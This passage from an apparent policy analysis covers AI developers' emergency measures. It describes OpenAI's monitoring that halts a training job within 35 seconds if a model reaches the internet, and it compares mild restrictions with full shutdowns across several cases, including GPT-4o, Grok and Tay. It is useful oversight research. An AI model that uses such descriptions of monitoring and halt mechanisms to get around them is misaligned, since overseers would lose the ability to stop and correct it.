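The 35-second halt can be a small part of the total delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both stages took the full time, the halt would add about 1% to that hour. However, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

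Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT or the API. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own ways to take models offline and handle emergencies. Stopping a research job is also an easier decision, because it delays the company's staff but does not break customers' products.

### The documented cases

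Too few cases are public to settle whether milder measures bring earlier action or delay shutdown. In two of them, a mild measure came first and did not obviously delay a stronger one. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday and began a full rollback the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July 2026 attack affected Hugging Face and four other services. After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the jobs individually as they met new requirements. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The partial pause may have made the later one easier to accept, or OpenAI may have needed the wider pause from the start.

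Grok's image tools better fit the view that milder measures delay shutdown, because xAI's paywall let subscribers keep making abusive images for five more days before X announced wider limits. The Fable 5 order doesn't clearly fit either view. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory suggests that officials would hesitate to use such a drastic power, but the Commerce Department used it within a day of Amazon's warning. Microsoft and Meta quickly withdrew Tay and Galactica, which few customers depended on. This suggests that the disruption a shutdown would cause matters more than the number of milder options.

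These six cases come from five developers, and one concerns research rather than a deployed model. None shows what the developer would have done without a milder option. The public record probably omits some small restrictions that worked and some shutdowns that developers considered and rejected, because developers have little reason to announce either.

Regulators could collect better evidence by requiring developers to keep a short record of each serious incident. The record would state how likely the developer thought the danger was, how much harm it expected a restriction to prevent, whether it considered a shutdown, and what later tests found. With a few dozen records, researchers could check whether developers tend to overestimate how much harm their restrictions prevent, the error that made the milder option harmful in the worked example.
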